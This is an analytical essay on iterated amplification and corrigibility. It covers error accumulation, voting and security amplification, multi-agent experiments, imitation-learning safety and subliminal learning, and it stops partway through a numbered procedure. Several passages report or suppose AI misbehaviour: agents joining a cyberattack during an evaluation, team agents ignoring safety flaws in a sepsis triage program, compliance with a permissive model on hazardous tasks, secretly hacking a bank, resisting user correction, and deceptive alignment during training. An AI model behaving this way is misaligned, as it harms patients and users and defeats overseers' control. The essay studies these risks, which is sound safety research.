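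A basin of attraction is a set of starting points from which a system moves towards the same end state. Christiano thinks corrigibility has a broad one. He compares successive AI systems to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, who drift back down if they stray a little up the side. Agents that have to copy human values exactly are more like people on a balance beam. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* identifies this as his reason for thinking corrigible agents are safer than ambitious value learners.

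If Christiano is right, corrigibility is a much better invariant than benignity. Agents would correct small errors, and developers could treat failures as separate events instead of worrying about every slight change. A group of agents whose values had begun to drift would keep trying to notice and reverse the drift, unless it was large enough to destroy their corrigibility. He acknowledges that the argument is "not at all formal" and that some small changes to a mind would surely make it stop being corrigible.

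### Doubts about corrigibility

Even sympathetic readers have had trouble with the definition of corrigibility. One thought Christiano's list of helpful behaviours required a nearly human ability to understand the overseer, which the weak agents at the start of the chain would lack. Christiano answered that he meant agents that help to the best of their abilities, however limited. The same reader then could not tell "corrigible" from "aligned". Christiano said that he had no simple definition, and in 2017 he had estimated about a 50% chance that researchers could state a clean definition in advance and use it to analyse AI systems.

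Manipulation is an especially difficult case. A critic imagines an AI system that can convince anyone of anything in an hour of gentle, enjoyable conversation. No list of forbidden behaviours would rule this out, since every sentence might be harmless. Christiano would judge the conversation by its purpose. If asked whether he wanted his AI system to change his values without his knowledge, he would say no, however pleasant the process. He could also ask the system what it was trying to achieve and correct it if he disliked the answer, though this works only if the answer is honest.

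Christiano expects agents to learn corrigibility, along with other useful habits of reasoning, from people who supervise the steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced the idea to AI research, would not rely on any version too complicated for people to formalise and check. He worries that an agent might seem corrigible while it was less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme ways when it reconsidered the same principle after becoming more intelligent. Christiano doubts that an agent would reconsider corrigibility this way, because he expects it to shape how the agent reasons rather than be a rule the agent consults. But he grants that learned corrigibility, like anything learned, can fail in unfamiliar situations, so it cannot be the safeguard against such failures.

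Sceptics and defenders also disagree about how common this kind of stability is. A neural network can change in millions of ways, and sceptics find it unlikely that every small change leads back towards corrigibility. Defenders reply that training makes only a few kinds of change at all likely, and that only those need to lead back.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* accepts that developers will correct the faults they can see, but argues that dangerous faults will remain after the visible ones are fixed. It compares developers to a shipbuilder who can test a new design only on a lake but has to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. He can find leaks and bad handling on the lake, but he needs a theory of the stresses involved to learn what large waves do to a worn hull.

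In a laboratory, an AI system has little control and has thought little about its own goals. Its behaviour there may not show how it will behave after it has helped to run ten large research projects and improved itself. A corrigible system would report any flaw it noticed, but, like its developers, it would be guessing about its own future behaviour. Training it on examples of each bad behaviour might remove the cause or might only teach it to pass the tests. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* warns, in effect, that Goodhart's law would apply to any imperfect test for alignment used in every round.

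The shipbuilder essay concludes that the iterative path is almost guaranteed to fail. This estimate comes from its author's attempts to imagine flaws that would pass every test, which the author admits is hard to do without bias. The analogy is more persuasive than the estimate. Like tests on the lake, evidence that weak agents correct their errors covers only weak agents, and Christiano offers no theory of how far this self-correction extends to stronger ones.

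Corrigibility in a narrower sense may be easier to define. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 paper, defines corrigible goals as those that allow changes requested through designated channels. It reports that earlier work had not specified any goal that was both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives, and proposes a way to make nearly any goal corrigible without losing performance. The method uses predictions of how much reward the agent would get if it could prevent updates without sacrificing reward. Such an agent would let people retrain it or shut it down, but Christiano's inductive argument also requires agents that actively help make their successors more corrigible.

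### How errors add up

Nobody has measured the chance that a round of training destroys alignment, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose that alignment is all or nothing, each round has an independent 1 per cent chance of destroying it, and nothing restores it. The chance that it survives 50 rounds is then 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent.

One of Armstrong's readers pointed out that developers might want each agent to be only slightly more capable than the last, so that the overseer can judge it more easily, but that smaller steps require more rounds. Ten rounds with a 1 per cent risk each are about as dangerous as one round with a 10 per cent risk, so dividing a large step into ten helps only if each small step has less than about a tenth of the original risk.

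Gradual errors behave differently. Let eₙ be the size of the error after n rounds, with 100 per cent standing for complete failure. Each round multiplies the error it inherits by c and adds a new error d:

eₙ₊₁ = c × eₙ + d

If c is less than 1, the error levels off at d / (1 − c). When errors halve each round and every round adds 1 per cent, they settle at 2 per cent. When inherited errors grow by 20 per cent a round, the same small addition leads to complete failure by round 17:

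| Round | Chance that alignment survives (1% risk per round) | Error if it halves each round (c = 0.5) | Error if it grows by 20% each round (c = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 95% | 1.9% | 7% |
| 10 | 90% | 2.0% | 26% |
| 17 | 84% | 2.0% | Over 100% |
| 50 | 61% | 2.0% | Over 100% |

Christiano's ravine amounts to a claim that c is less than 1, at least for small errors. Leike and colleagues hope to bring c below 1 by using several agents together and by training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. The formula does not fit Armstrong's example, in which the error is zero in every familiar situation and then suddenly enormous.

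### Reliability amplification

Delegation can multiply failures within a single round. If a person uses ten copies of an agent and one failed copy ruins the result, a 1 per cent failure rate for each copy becomes nearly 10 per cent for the group. If the next agent inherits the group's rate and also works in a group of ten, the second group fails about 63 per cent of the time.

In 2016 Christiano proposed reliability amplification to counter this. Three agents discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and each votes for all the proposals it approves of. The group takes the proposal with the most approval, or picks at random if there is a tie. In the best case, two good agents always recognise each other's proposals and outvote a bad one. If each agent fails independently with probability ε, the group fails only when at least two of them do:

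3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³

For ε = 1 per cent, this is about 0.03 per cent. Ten units, each protected by such a vote, would together fail about 0.3 per cent of the time. This is still less often than the single agent at the start, so in this idealised case capability and reliability can both increase.

Computer engineers use the same trick when they run a calculation three times and keep the majority answer. Voting is harder to apply to decisions because a decision may have many good answers. Christiano imagines 99 good answers and one bad one, with each agent choosing at random. If the good agents can't recognise the merit of each other's answers, the group can't single out the bad one, and its failure rate stays at 1 per cent. On a long project, three agents may each have a sensible plan, but once the group adopts one, the other two agents must also understand it well enough to take over if its author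 fails.

The agents also need similar abilities, since a bad agent that is much cleverer than the others could win the argument. Arguing takes time that the agents could spend on the problem. Each round of voting therefore reduces capability somewhat, and the rounds of delegation have to make up for the loss.

In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano illustrates random failure by supposing that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A group of his copies might reduce this to one day in a billion, because two copies are very unlikely to feel the urge at the same time.

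This reasoning depends on the copies failing at different times. If a particular argument or instruction triggers the urge, every copy that reads it will be affected, and they will all vote the same way. Christiano treats reducing such failures as a separate problem, security amplification. One of his readers asked where purely random failures would come from, since an agent would presumably turn against its overseer in response to something. If most failures have a trigger, voting among copies will do little for alignment.

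### Voting over a million steps

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested how far voting can suppress ordinary mistakes. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models working alone usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

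The researchers gave every move to a separate call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from OpenAI. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the position it would produce. The program kept asking until one answer had k more votes than any other. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

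1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

Suppose one vote in a thousand is wrong, roughly the error rate the researchers found for answers of normal length. Without voting, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero. If an answer must lead by k = 2 votes to be accepted, the chance is about 35 per cent, and with k = 3 it is about 99.9 per cent. They used k = 3, and the system made every move correctly. By their formula, the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks would need few extra votes.

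Some errors were correlated even here. If they had been independent, at most one or two steps should have had wrong answers in both of the first two votes. There were many more such steps when the program accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the number by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since both were signs that the model had become confused, but one step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

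The experiment is strong evidence that a system can follow a known procedure for a very long time without an error. However, the prompt supplied the strategy, and every move had a single correct answer. The method also assumes that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one, an assumption that can fail on a much shorter puzzle.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) used Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces change places by sliding and jumping. With 13 pieces on each side, the solution takes only 195 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini, working one move at a time, failed beyond 11 pieces a side. It was almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. Suppose it gets a hard move wrong 60 per cent of the time and always makes the same mistake. By the formula above, a vote with k = 3 then picks the wrong move 77 per cent of the time, and k = 6 raises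 that to 92 per cent.

Their remedy is to let the model look further ahead. When the votes on a move disagree, the program prompts the model for eight moves at once, starting from the current position and from recent ones. A mistake may then lead to a contradiction that the model detects and corrects. This allowed o4-mini to solve the puzzle with 13 pieces a side. But the program looks ahead only after a disagreement, so it accepts a wrong move if every vote supports it.

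Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models mostly had trouble with different moves, which suggests that a group of different models would be more reliable than copies of one. In iterated amplification, all the copies of Aₙ have the same training and the same weaknesses. Developers could train several versions of Aₙ separately, but these may still learn the same mistakes if one overseer supplies the training signal for all of them.

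## Whether a system built from aligned agents is aligned

Voting protects a group against members that fail, but the first premise of the inductive argument requires that a person working with many copies of Aₙ form an aligned system when every copy is aligned. "A giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned," Christiano wrote in one online discussion, adding that the argument for his own scheme isn't trivial.

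### Workers who cannot see the whole

In 2018 Yudkowsky wrote a long criticism of iterated amplification, and Christiano replied point by point. Yudkowsky began by saying that a system made of aligned parts can still produce output that is not aligned, which he expected Christiano to accept. He argued that the scheme therefore needs some further assumption, and he could not tell what it was.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows only English follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols and produces replies in good Chinese. Searle argued that the room understands nothing, because the man doesn't. Yudkowsky concluded instead that a whole can understand something that none of its parts understands. But then the man's own preferences have no effect on what the room does. If the symbols are a restaurant order, he can't ask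 for the dish he would like, because he doesn't know he is ordering food.

Christiano once described amplification to Yudkowsky as people who each live for a single day and pass on one another's phone numbers, with nobody understanding the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". If kind people carry out the steps of a computer program by hand, their kindness does not change what the program does. Letting them break the rules wouldn't help much, because they could not tell which steps led to harm.

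Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus. Each worker starts the day knowing arithmetic and can get as far as algebra by evening. He chose the method because he knew of no everyday comparison that would explain it well enough for someone to use it. He thought such workers could invent it only by running a program that did the understanding for them, like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. Christiano's example of a relativity textbook raises the question of whether the workers could write the book at all. Yudkowsky worried that if they succeeded by running such a program, its aims would matter instead of theirs.

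Christiano replied that he had never argued that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". He believed that misalignment comes from some process in the system that searches among possibilities and selects for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds capability without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat.

On this account, the workers don't have to understand the whole. If a thousand clerks add up a census, none of them knows the population until the end, but the total is still right because nothing in the process favours a wrong one. If the clerks instead score lines for a politician's speech, and the campaign keeps the lines that score best, the speech may inflame its audience even if every clerk scores honestly, because the process selects lines for their effect.

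Yudkowsky also doubted that the combined system could keep improving. He imagined a Go-playing network that chooses better moves the longer it runs. Trainers could teach a second network to start from the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, run the second network further, and repeat. If the trainers never check who wins, they can rely only on the network's own evaluations, and further rounds are useless once those evaluations stop improving. Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as she likes, but he expected that people would eventually reach good enough answers.

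Yudkowsky then described a worse possibility, that the workers might collectively search for whatever earned their approval, and a powerful search would find ways to trick them. Christiano agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimisation, "and then we're back to square one". He thought they really disagreed about how far people can break thinking into parts, and he hoped to settle this by finding simple tasks on which their predictions differed and testing them.

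To win the argument, Yudkowsky would need a task that powerful agents must be able to do and that small aligned workers can do only by running a search they can't follow. Hessian-free optimisation is a candidate, but he supported it with intuition, and Christiano believed that groups could do things that looked harder. Christiano has more to show, because he needs both a way of combining agents that reaches high capability and a reason to believe that no step, in any round, selects for something harmful. Success on a few test tasks would be evidence of capability but would leave the question of harmful selection mostly open.

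### Search inside the amplification step

A reader asked Christiano whether amplification could reproduce creative insight, since a person who can't explain how she found a solution can't divide her method among copies.

Christiano answered that amplification can learn to be creative if reinforcement learning can, at least "if you don't care about alignment". The overseer can have her copies try a huge number of candidates and keep the best. He conceded that amplification then has the same structure as reinforcement learning. AlphaZero works this way, and Christiano and colleagues call iterated amplification closely related to expert iteration, a more general form of AlphaZero's method.

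Suppose the task is to find a string of 20 ones and zeros that passes some test. There are 1,048,576 candidates, and each extra digit doubles the number. Another reader suggested that the agent could train on short strings first and learn to estimate how likely each beginning is to lead to a solution. If its estimates were always right, the overseer could build a 20-digit string with 40 questions, two for each digit, which would make the search practical.

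The search may not be safe, however. Suppose the candidates are plans, the copies score them, and one plan in a million would fool the copies into giving it the highest score. If the overseer searches a million random plans, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one will fool the copies. If one does, the search will choose it because it scores best. This is Goodhart's law at work inside the overseer, even though every copy judged honestly. Christiano therefore described the difficult problem as adding the search "without introducing malign optimization".

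The search can also be hard to recognise. In an example from *universality and security amplification*, the group asks "What does the user want?" and gets a description of her values. It then asks which behaviour is best according to that description. Both questions look harmless, but together they lead the group to maximise a description that may be wrong, and the behaviour it ranks best could include stopping the user from correcting it.

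In a later discussion, Christiano said this second question would never be reliably safe, however good the description. He suggested the group instead ask what it should do given its best guess about her values, which leaves room to check with her and learn more. If a copy finds that its plan depends on taking away her ability to stop it, it should also notice that this step is bad. He thought a group could probably work this way throughout, though he wasn't sure, and expected it to need more copies to perform as well.

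Selection can also happen without anyone asking for it. Ideas and habits spread from copy to copy, and those that spread best may come to dominate the group whether or not they serve the user. Christiano hoped to control this with the same methods that protect the group from failing members. The question about values worried him more, because a sensible overseer could ask it in good faith. She would have to know which kinds of optimisation cause trouble, and researchers have no theory that tells them this. He expected things to go well only because he expected researchers to develop one. The first premise, as he states it, therefore depends on knowledge that the overseer does not yet have.

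### The translation example

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and frequent critic of the scheme, proposed a case in which dividing a task destroys the ability to do it. A woman has learned French from years of reading and conversation. She can translate a sentence, but she can't write out the rules she uses. If amplification splits the sentence so that no copy sees all of it, the copies can't use most of what she knows. The French word *avocat* can mean a lawyer or an avocado, and a copy that sees only that word can't tell which is meant.

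Christiano accepts the loss and proposes to keep dividing tasks. The quality of translation will fall, and after enough rounds the group may know no French and have to rely on a dictionary. He calls the result an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common queries. He hopes that enough copies of her could still solve hard problems by drawing on books, data and human experts.

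Christiano sketched how a group might replace a translator's unspoken knowledge with explicit questions. One copy would divide a sentence in two and ask others for the possible meanings of each half. It would then ask which combinations make sense, how likely someone is to want to say each one, and how else they might have said it. A reader tested this on an English sentence about some of the undisciplined children in a class who couldn't sit still. The group would quickly find the literal meaning, that some of those children were restless, but the writer might also mean that the undisciplined children in general tended to be restless. Christiano admitted that the group would have to analyze the sentence much more deeply to find that reading, perhaps by searching a large database for similar phrases.

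Dai's more serious point was that alignment may depend on the same kind of knowledge. A person who tries to be helpful forms a picture of the user, uses it to work out what a request means, and weighs the request against the user's morals and need to stay in control. She can't explain how she does this, just as she can't explain how she translates. If she receives the task only in fragments, the group will take requests too literally and fail to notice when they are ambiguous.

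He gave the example of an AI system that is asked to make money and secretly hacks into a bank, unaware that its user would think this wrong. Christiano classed this as incompetence. He thought the system would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it expected the user to object. He also thought that a competent system would avoid such a mistake, and that the mistake was not severe enough to stop later systems from correcting it. This reply defends the first premise by setting a low bar for alignment. The group can count as aligned even if it badly misunderstands its user, but it then has to become competent before a misunderstanding does serious damage.

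### Security amplification

Showing each copy the whole sentence would solve the translation problem, but anything a person can read may also manipulate her. Christiano defines an attack as a series of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating. Voting among copies can't stop an attack, so security amplification is meant to combine agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

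His proposed method, meta-execution, keeps every copy from seeing the whole input. Suppose an agent fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". A separate copy could handle each word, while another worked only with a statement such as "[x] does not have property [y]", where the brackets stand for material that other copies hold. The group could then work out what the sentence means without any copy reading it. The copies can also vary their wording at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to steer them into producing the phrase themselves.

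The argument that this improves security runs as follows:

1. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on a single agent.
2. The group can split any question into simpler ones until it reaches basic questions of complexity k⁰, which it cannot split further.
3. If k⁰ is less than kᴬ, the group can keep splitting until every piece is too simple to be an attack.
4. The simplest attack on the group is therefore more complex than kᴬ. Building a group out of such groups raises the threshold again.

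To measure complexity, Christiano imagines picking questions at random by any method that isn't deliberately harmful. If µ(Q) is the probability of picking question Q, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up once in 1,024 picks has a complexity of 10 bits. Half the time, the procedure picks a subquestion that arose in answering another question, so a subquestion is simple if many larger questions lead to it. For example, "When did [a] happen?" helps decide both whether one event caused the Great Depression and whether another resulted from the Spanish flu.

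If each question leads to N subquestions, then

µ(Q′) > Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N

where the sum runs over all the questions Qᵢ that lead to the subquestion Q′. The subquestion is simpler than the original as long as the original makes up no more than 1/2N of that sum. For N = 16 the limit is 1/32, so a subquestion has to leave out about 5 bits of information about where it came from. Security thus comes directly from withholding context, which is also what made the translation worse.

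Experiments can partly settle whether basic questions are safe. Christiano calculates that a person who writes a question every 30 seconds will produce about 200,000 in a working year, and he thinks dedicated teams could test 100 million random questions for attacks. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions contain no attack on a careful overseer, but quite unsafe assuming this of 10³⁰. These figures correspond to about 27 and 100 bits on his scale, and he doesn't know where between them attacks would start to appear.

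*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* distinguishes two kinds of overseer that readers had tended to confuse. A high-bandwidth overseer accepts any request in ordinary language, while a low-bandwidth overseer accepts only inputs from a finite set. The high-bandwidth overseer can use most of what she knows but is easier to manipulate. One critic concluded that Christiano could make the system secure by dividing tasks into small pieces, or competitive by leaving the pieces larger, but not both. Christiano replied that he only wants a safe substitute for certain machine learning methods, and that copying human expertise raises separate problems. This narrows his claim considerably, because current language models learn much of what they know by copying human writing.

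Small inputs also protect only the individual copies. In a contest for criticisms of Christiano's scheme, one entrant argued that any group able to answer general questions can probably be made to run any program. An attacker could hide a program in the input, and the copies would carry it out one harmless step at a time. Each copy would see only a fragment, so none could recognise the program. This is the same problem as Yudkowsky's bureaucracy, except that an attacker chooses what the system computes. Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that meta-execution clearly can't work on its own, although he still found the basic approach plausible.

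### Resistance to formal analysis

Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, thinks such questions are hard to settle. In *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, she argues that analyzing capability amplification would require a theory of people as reasoners with limited time and computing power. She knew of no theory under which a hierarchy like HCH would work, and anyone who found one would still have to show that real people fit it. She sees a fundamental mismatch between the systems the scheme is meant to align, which learn from feedback, and the people inside it, who deliberate.

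Taylor also objects that the scheme rests on a series of plausible claims. Someone can find a claim plausible without having a detailed model of why it is true, and a proof needs such a model. Mathematicians can often proceed on a hunch because they know how to search for a proof or a counterexample. Taylor doubts that alignment research has an equivalent method.

Christiano replied that researchers could analyse the scheme using general notions such as optimisation power, without a complete theory of limited reasoners. He wanted plausible assumptions about the world, backed by very good evidence, and did not expect a formal proof that amplification works. When a reader asked how anyone could trust a process with opaque parts, he said he trusts his own future reasoning even though he will keep using toasters and textbooks that he hasn't fully analysed.

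The comparison is reasonable for a toaster, since nobody has selected toasters for their ability to change people's minds, but it is less reassuring for a trained copy whose answers shape the overseer's decisions. Taylor's criticism also applies to the argument about security, which depends entirely on the measure of complexity. Christiano wrote beside his definition that it could not possibly be the right one.

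### Groups of language-model agents

If theory can't settle the premise, experiments might test it. One recent incident provides little evidence. In August 2026, METR reported on OpenAI agents that had communicated with one another and joined in an attack on another company during a cybersecurity evaluation. Those agents were trained with reinforcement learning, and nobody had established that any of them was aligned. Their behaviour together is a serious warning about such agents, but it can't show that aligned agents stop being aligned when they are combined.

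*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites theoretical work in which capable, aligned agents with almost identical objectives still cause disastrous outcomes. Much of this work concerns agents that serve different people. In amplification, all the copies serve one overseer, so experiments with cooperative teams match amplification more closely.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compared single agents with organisations built from the same model. In ten of the twelve tasks, the agents wrote a business proposal for a client whose goal invited misconduct, such as a bank that wanted more profit from loans. Another model scored the proposals for business value and for adherence to the principles in Claude's published constitution. The organisations' proposals scored higher on business value but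 lower on ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher than the organisation on a seven-point ethics scale.

Some of that lead came from single agents refusing more often, since refusals earned perfect ethics scores. With refusals excluded, single agents still led by 2.27 points. Human raters who scored 74 of the proposals found a gap in the same direction.

The refusals show how a group can lose a scruple that its members have. When one agent in an organisation refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and passed their work to agents that were still contributing. The final proposal therefore drew on the willing members. This pattern of communication selected against objections, though no agent set out to silence them. Christiano had feared that habits spreading through a group might have a similar effect. Shen and colleagues also found that agents working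 on a narrow part of the problem dropped ethical limits that applied to the whole.

An agent's rank can also matter. In *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 fully carried out 22.5 per cent of a set of hazardous tasks when it worked alone, and 61.2 per cent when it took orders from a more permissive model. Defences applied to individual agents did not close the gap. This result applies less directly to amplification, because the copies take orders from an overseer who is supposed to be aligned. But it suggests that a copy may do for its superior what it would refuse to do alone, so one bad decision near the top of a hierarchy could spread downwards.

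An agent that carries out more than a fifth of hazardous tasks on its own is hardly aligned to begin with. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes this point about several studies of groups, which define alignment differently and don't establish that the members were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The experiments therefore don't refute the first premise as Christiano states it, but they do undermine a looser version that developers might be tempted to rely on, that models which pass safety tests individually will behave as well in a team.

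Testing a small team of agents may not show how a large one will behave, and amplification depends on hierarchies far larger than anyone could test in full. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that the collective bias of a group of language-model agents depends non-linearly on the group's size, with shifts in the kind of behaviour as well as its strength.

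In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the gap and ways to close it. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice, because meeting both was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating the required 27 of them while discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

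A single agent did the whole job in one condition. In the other, a manager divided it among eight programmers, all running on the same model. The table gives the change in the share of sepsis cases caught:

| Model | Team compared with a single agent |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | About 59 percentage points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | About 5 points lower |
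| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 1 point lower |

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients than the single agent did. On another task the same model had the smallest gap, so capability alone does not predict the size of the gap. The teams did, however, save money, as instructed. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the standard because that agent could see the whole decision.

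They attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished system was safe. When they found a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Each was doing its assigned task, which is usually what developers want from an agent. Reviewing one another's code did not reliably help, even with instructions to consider safety, and a group chat helped only partly.

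The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing the work, and for one programmer to be responsible for the safety of the finished program, with the authority to change any part of it. This worked because a single agent could run the program, see which patients it missed and understand why. For a task beyond human scale, no copy could consider the whole system at once, and meta-execution would, by design, prevent any copy from trying. An overseer could still assign some copies to ask about overall safety, but they would have to rely on what other copies told them.

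## Whether a trained successor keeps its overseer's alignment

The second premise of the inductive argument is that if a person and many copies of Aₙ make an aligned overseer, the next agent can learn from that overseer without losing the alignment. In a 2018 online discussion, one reader argued that whether this holds depends on how the new agent learns. Suppose that A₀ is a rock and that in each round one person consults two copies of the current agent. If every new agent imitates the group that trains it, Aₙ imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people. The reader thought this was safe, but considered the scheme unsafe if each new agent instead tries to maximize a reward that the group gives it.

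### The case that imitation is safe

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind defend the first half of the reader's claim. They consider whether a very advanced system trained to imitate people might take control of humanity and then cause or allow human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained such control and that very few who did would accept extinction, so a system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a person. Since training pushes the system to be indistinguishable from people, they think anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to justify every step of the scenario.

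They answer six such stories, most of which involve part of the imitator taking over the whole. Yudkowsky, for example, has argued that a system that can imitate people making plans must contain the ability to plan. They consider a version in which this inner planner decides to gain control over people, and reply that a planner only produces a plan. If the imitator works out which emails a manager would send to have some computers built, nothing gets built until someone sends the emails, and the argument gives no reason to think any part of the imitator would send them.

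In 2019, Hubinger and others described a more troubling possibility, called deceptive alignment. A model might have a goal of its own and understand that training will change it if it behaves badly. It would imitate people perfectly during training and pursue its own goal afterwards, so its behaviour in training would not reveal that goal.

Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt that a scheming component would survive in a model trained to imitate people. First, training keeps whatever helps to predict human behaviour, and a component can do that without any beliefs about a world that continues after the current prediction. Second, to imitate people so well, the model must contain a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the schemer only approves that part's answer every time, which is trivial to do. Cohen and Hutter therefore expect training to replace the schemer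 with something that always approves, or to put its parameters to better use.

They acknowledge that the second reason depends on how the network is built and is harder to apply when the two parts share parameters, and they don't call the argument conclusive. But the 2019 paper claimed only that deceptive alignment might happen, and its examples came from reinforcement learning.

Their conclusion is also weaker than the second premise, because an agent can fall far short of alignment without causing human extinction. A faithful copy of a careless or dishonest person would be one example. The argument also relies on what is known about human beings, but after ten rounds the agent is imitating the equivalent of 1,023 people working through trained copies, and nobody has a record of how such a group behaves.

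### Learning to plan without human limits

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger argues that imitation may go wrong because people plan. A flexible model that favours simple explanations should learn a good approximation of the process behind human decisions, which includes planning, but it is unlikely to learn that process exactly. A person may look only a few years ahead, or care less about further gains once she has enough, and the model may learn to plan without these limits. Such a planner could be dangerous, because control and resources help with almost any goal.

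Krueger was very uncertain how much this matters. He noted that small mistakes in imitation might be harmless and that developers could restrict training to models that can't plan in this way.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a system clever enough to take over the world should be able to distinguish human planning from unlimited planning. A scientist may spend hours on the wording of a paper, but she doesn't first seize the world's resources to make it perfect. Unlimited planning may be simpler to describe, but the model has to fit all the behaviour in its training data. A theory in which people plan without limit in a few situations and within human limits in all the others is more complicated than one in which they always plan within human limits.

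Evidence can quickly overcome a preference for simplicity. Suppose an ideal learner initially considers unlimited planning 1,000 times as likely as human planning. Each time a person does something that is twice as probable under human planning, that ratio halves. After 10 such observations, the two theories are about equally likely, and after 30, human planning is about a million times as likely as unlimited planning.

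The online post *Just Imitate Humans?* made a similar point. Krueger called it a very good argument but was not sure how decisive it was, because he was thinking of a neural network rather than an ideal learner. Networks often seem to grasp a general idea suddenly and learn its exceptions later. A network might therefore learn to plan before it learns how people limit their plans, and Krueger thought this could leave "a dangerous window of time" during training.

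His point still holds after the reply, because the reply describes a learner that has already taken all its evidence into account. Whether the window is dangerous depends on what a half-trained network can affect. The evidence also has a gap, since the ratio halves only in situations where the two kinds of planner would behave differently. Records of people answering routine questions may include few such situations, and each new agent in the chain has options that nobody had when the records were made.

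### When the copy cannot match the original

Christiano raises a more basic problem in *Against mimicry*. An imitator is attractive because it is guaranteed never to do anything its user wouldn't do. But machines and people have different abilities, and an agent that can't match a person exactly has to approximate her somehow.

He imagines a robot that learns to stack blocks by imitating a person. The person succeeds 95 per cent of the time, in about three seconds. In the other 5 per cent, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds. It can also knock the pile over in almost exactly the way she does.

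On many natural definitions, the best imitation is to fail every time. If the robot fails with probability q, the chance that it does the same as the person on a given trial is

0.05 × q

which is highest when q = 1. Slow successes don't count, because she never stacks blocks slowly. Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Measured from the robot's behaviour to the person's, it is log(1/0.05), or about 3, if the robot always fails. If the robot ever stacks the blocks slowly, the divergence is infinite.

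The user wants a slow success, which never appears in the demonstrations. Christiano concludes that imitation doesn't guarantee that the agent will do only what its user would do, and that people wouldn't want such a guarantee anyway. The obvious remedy is to have someone score how well the robot achieves what the person was trying to do and train it to maximise that score, but then the robot is maximising again instead of copying.

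*Just Imitate Humans?* expresses less concern. It argues that with enough data and a good learning method, an imitator should learn every human ability it is capable of learning, and that wanting it to solve the task by its own methods amounts to wanting some other kind of safe, powerful agent. One participant in the discussion objected that accurate imitation could take a lot of resources. An imitator has to reproduce human quirks irrelevant to the task, while an agent pursuing a goal can ignore them, so developers might build a dangerous agent long before they could build a safe imitation of a person.

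Iterated amplification makes Christiano's problem hard to avoid, because the new agent is supposed to do quickly, in one step, what a person and many copies of the previous agent worked out slowly. In the 2018 experiments, the new agent was always slightly less accurate than its overseer, but this led only to wrong answers on puzzles with known solutions. If the overseer's work includes checking whether a transit plan would harm anyone, an agent that cannot do everything she does may learn to write equally confident plans without checking them.

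### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An imitator can also copy things that nobody meant to teach. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire another model's preferences from data that seem to have nothing to do with them. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which they largely followed in their own experiments:

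1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love a particular animal, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A program throws away any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. A student model trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

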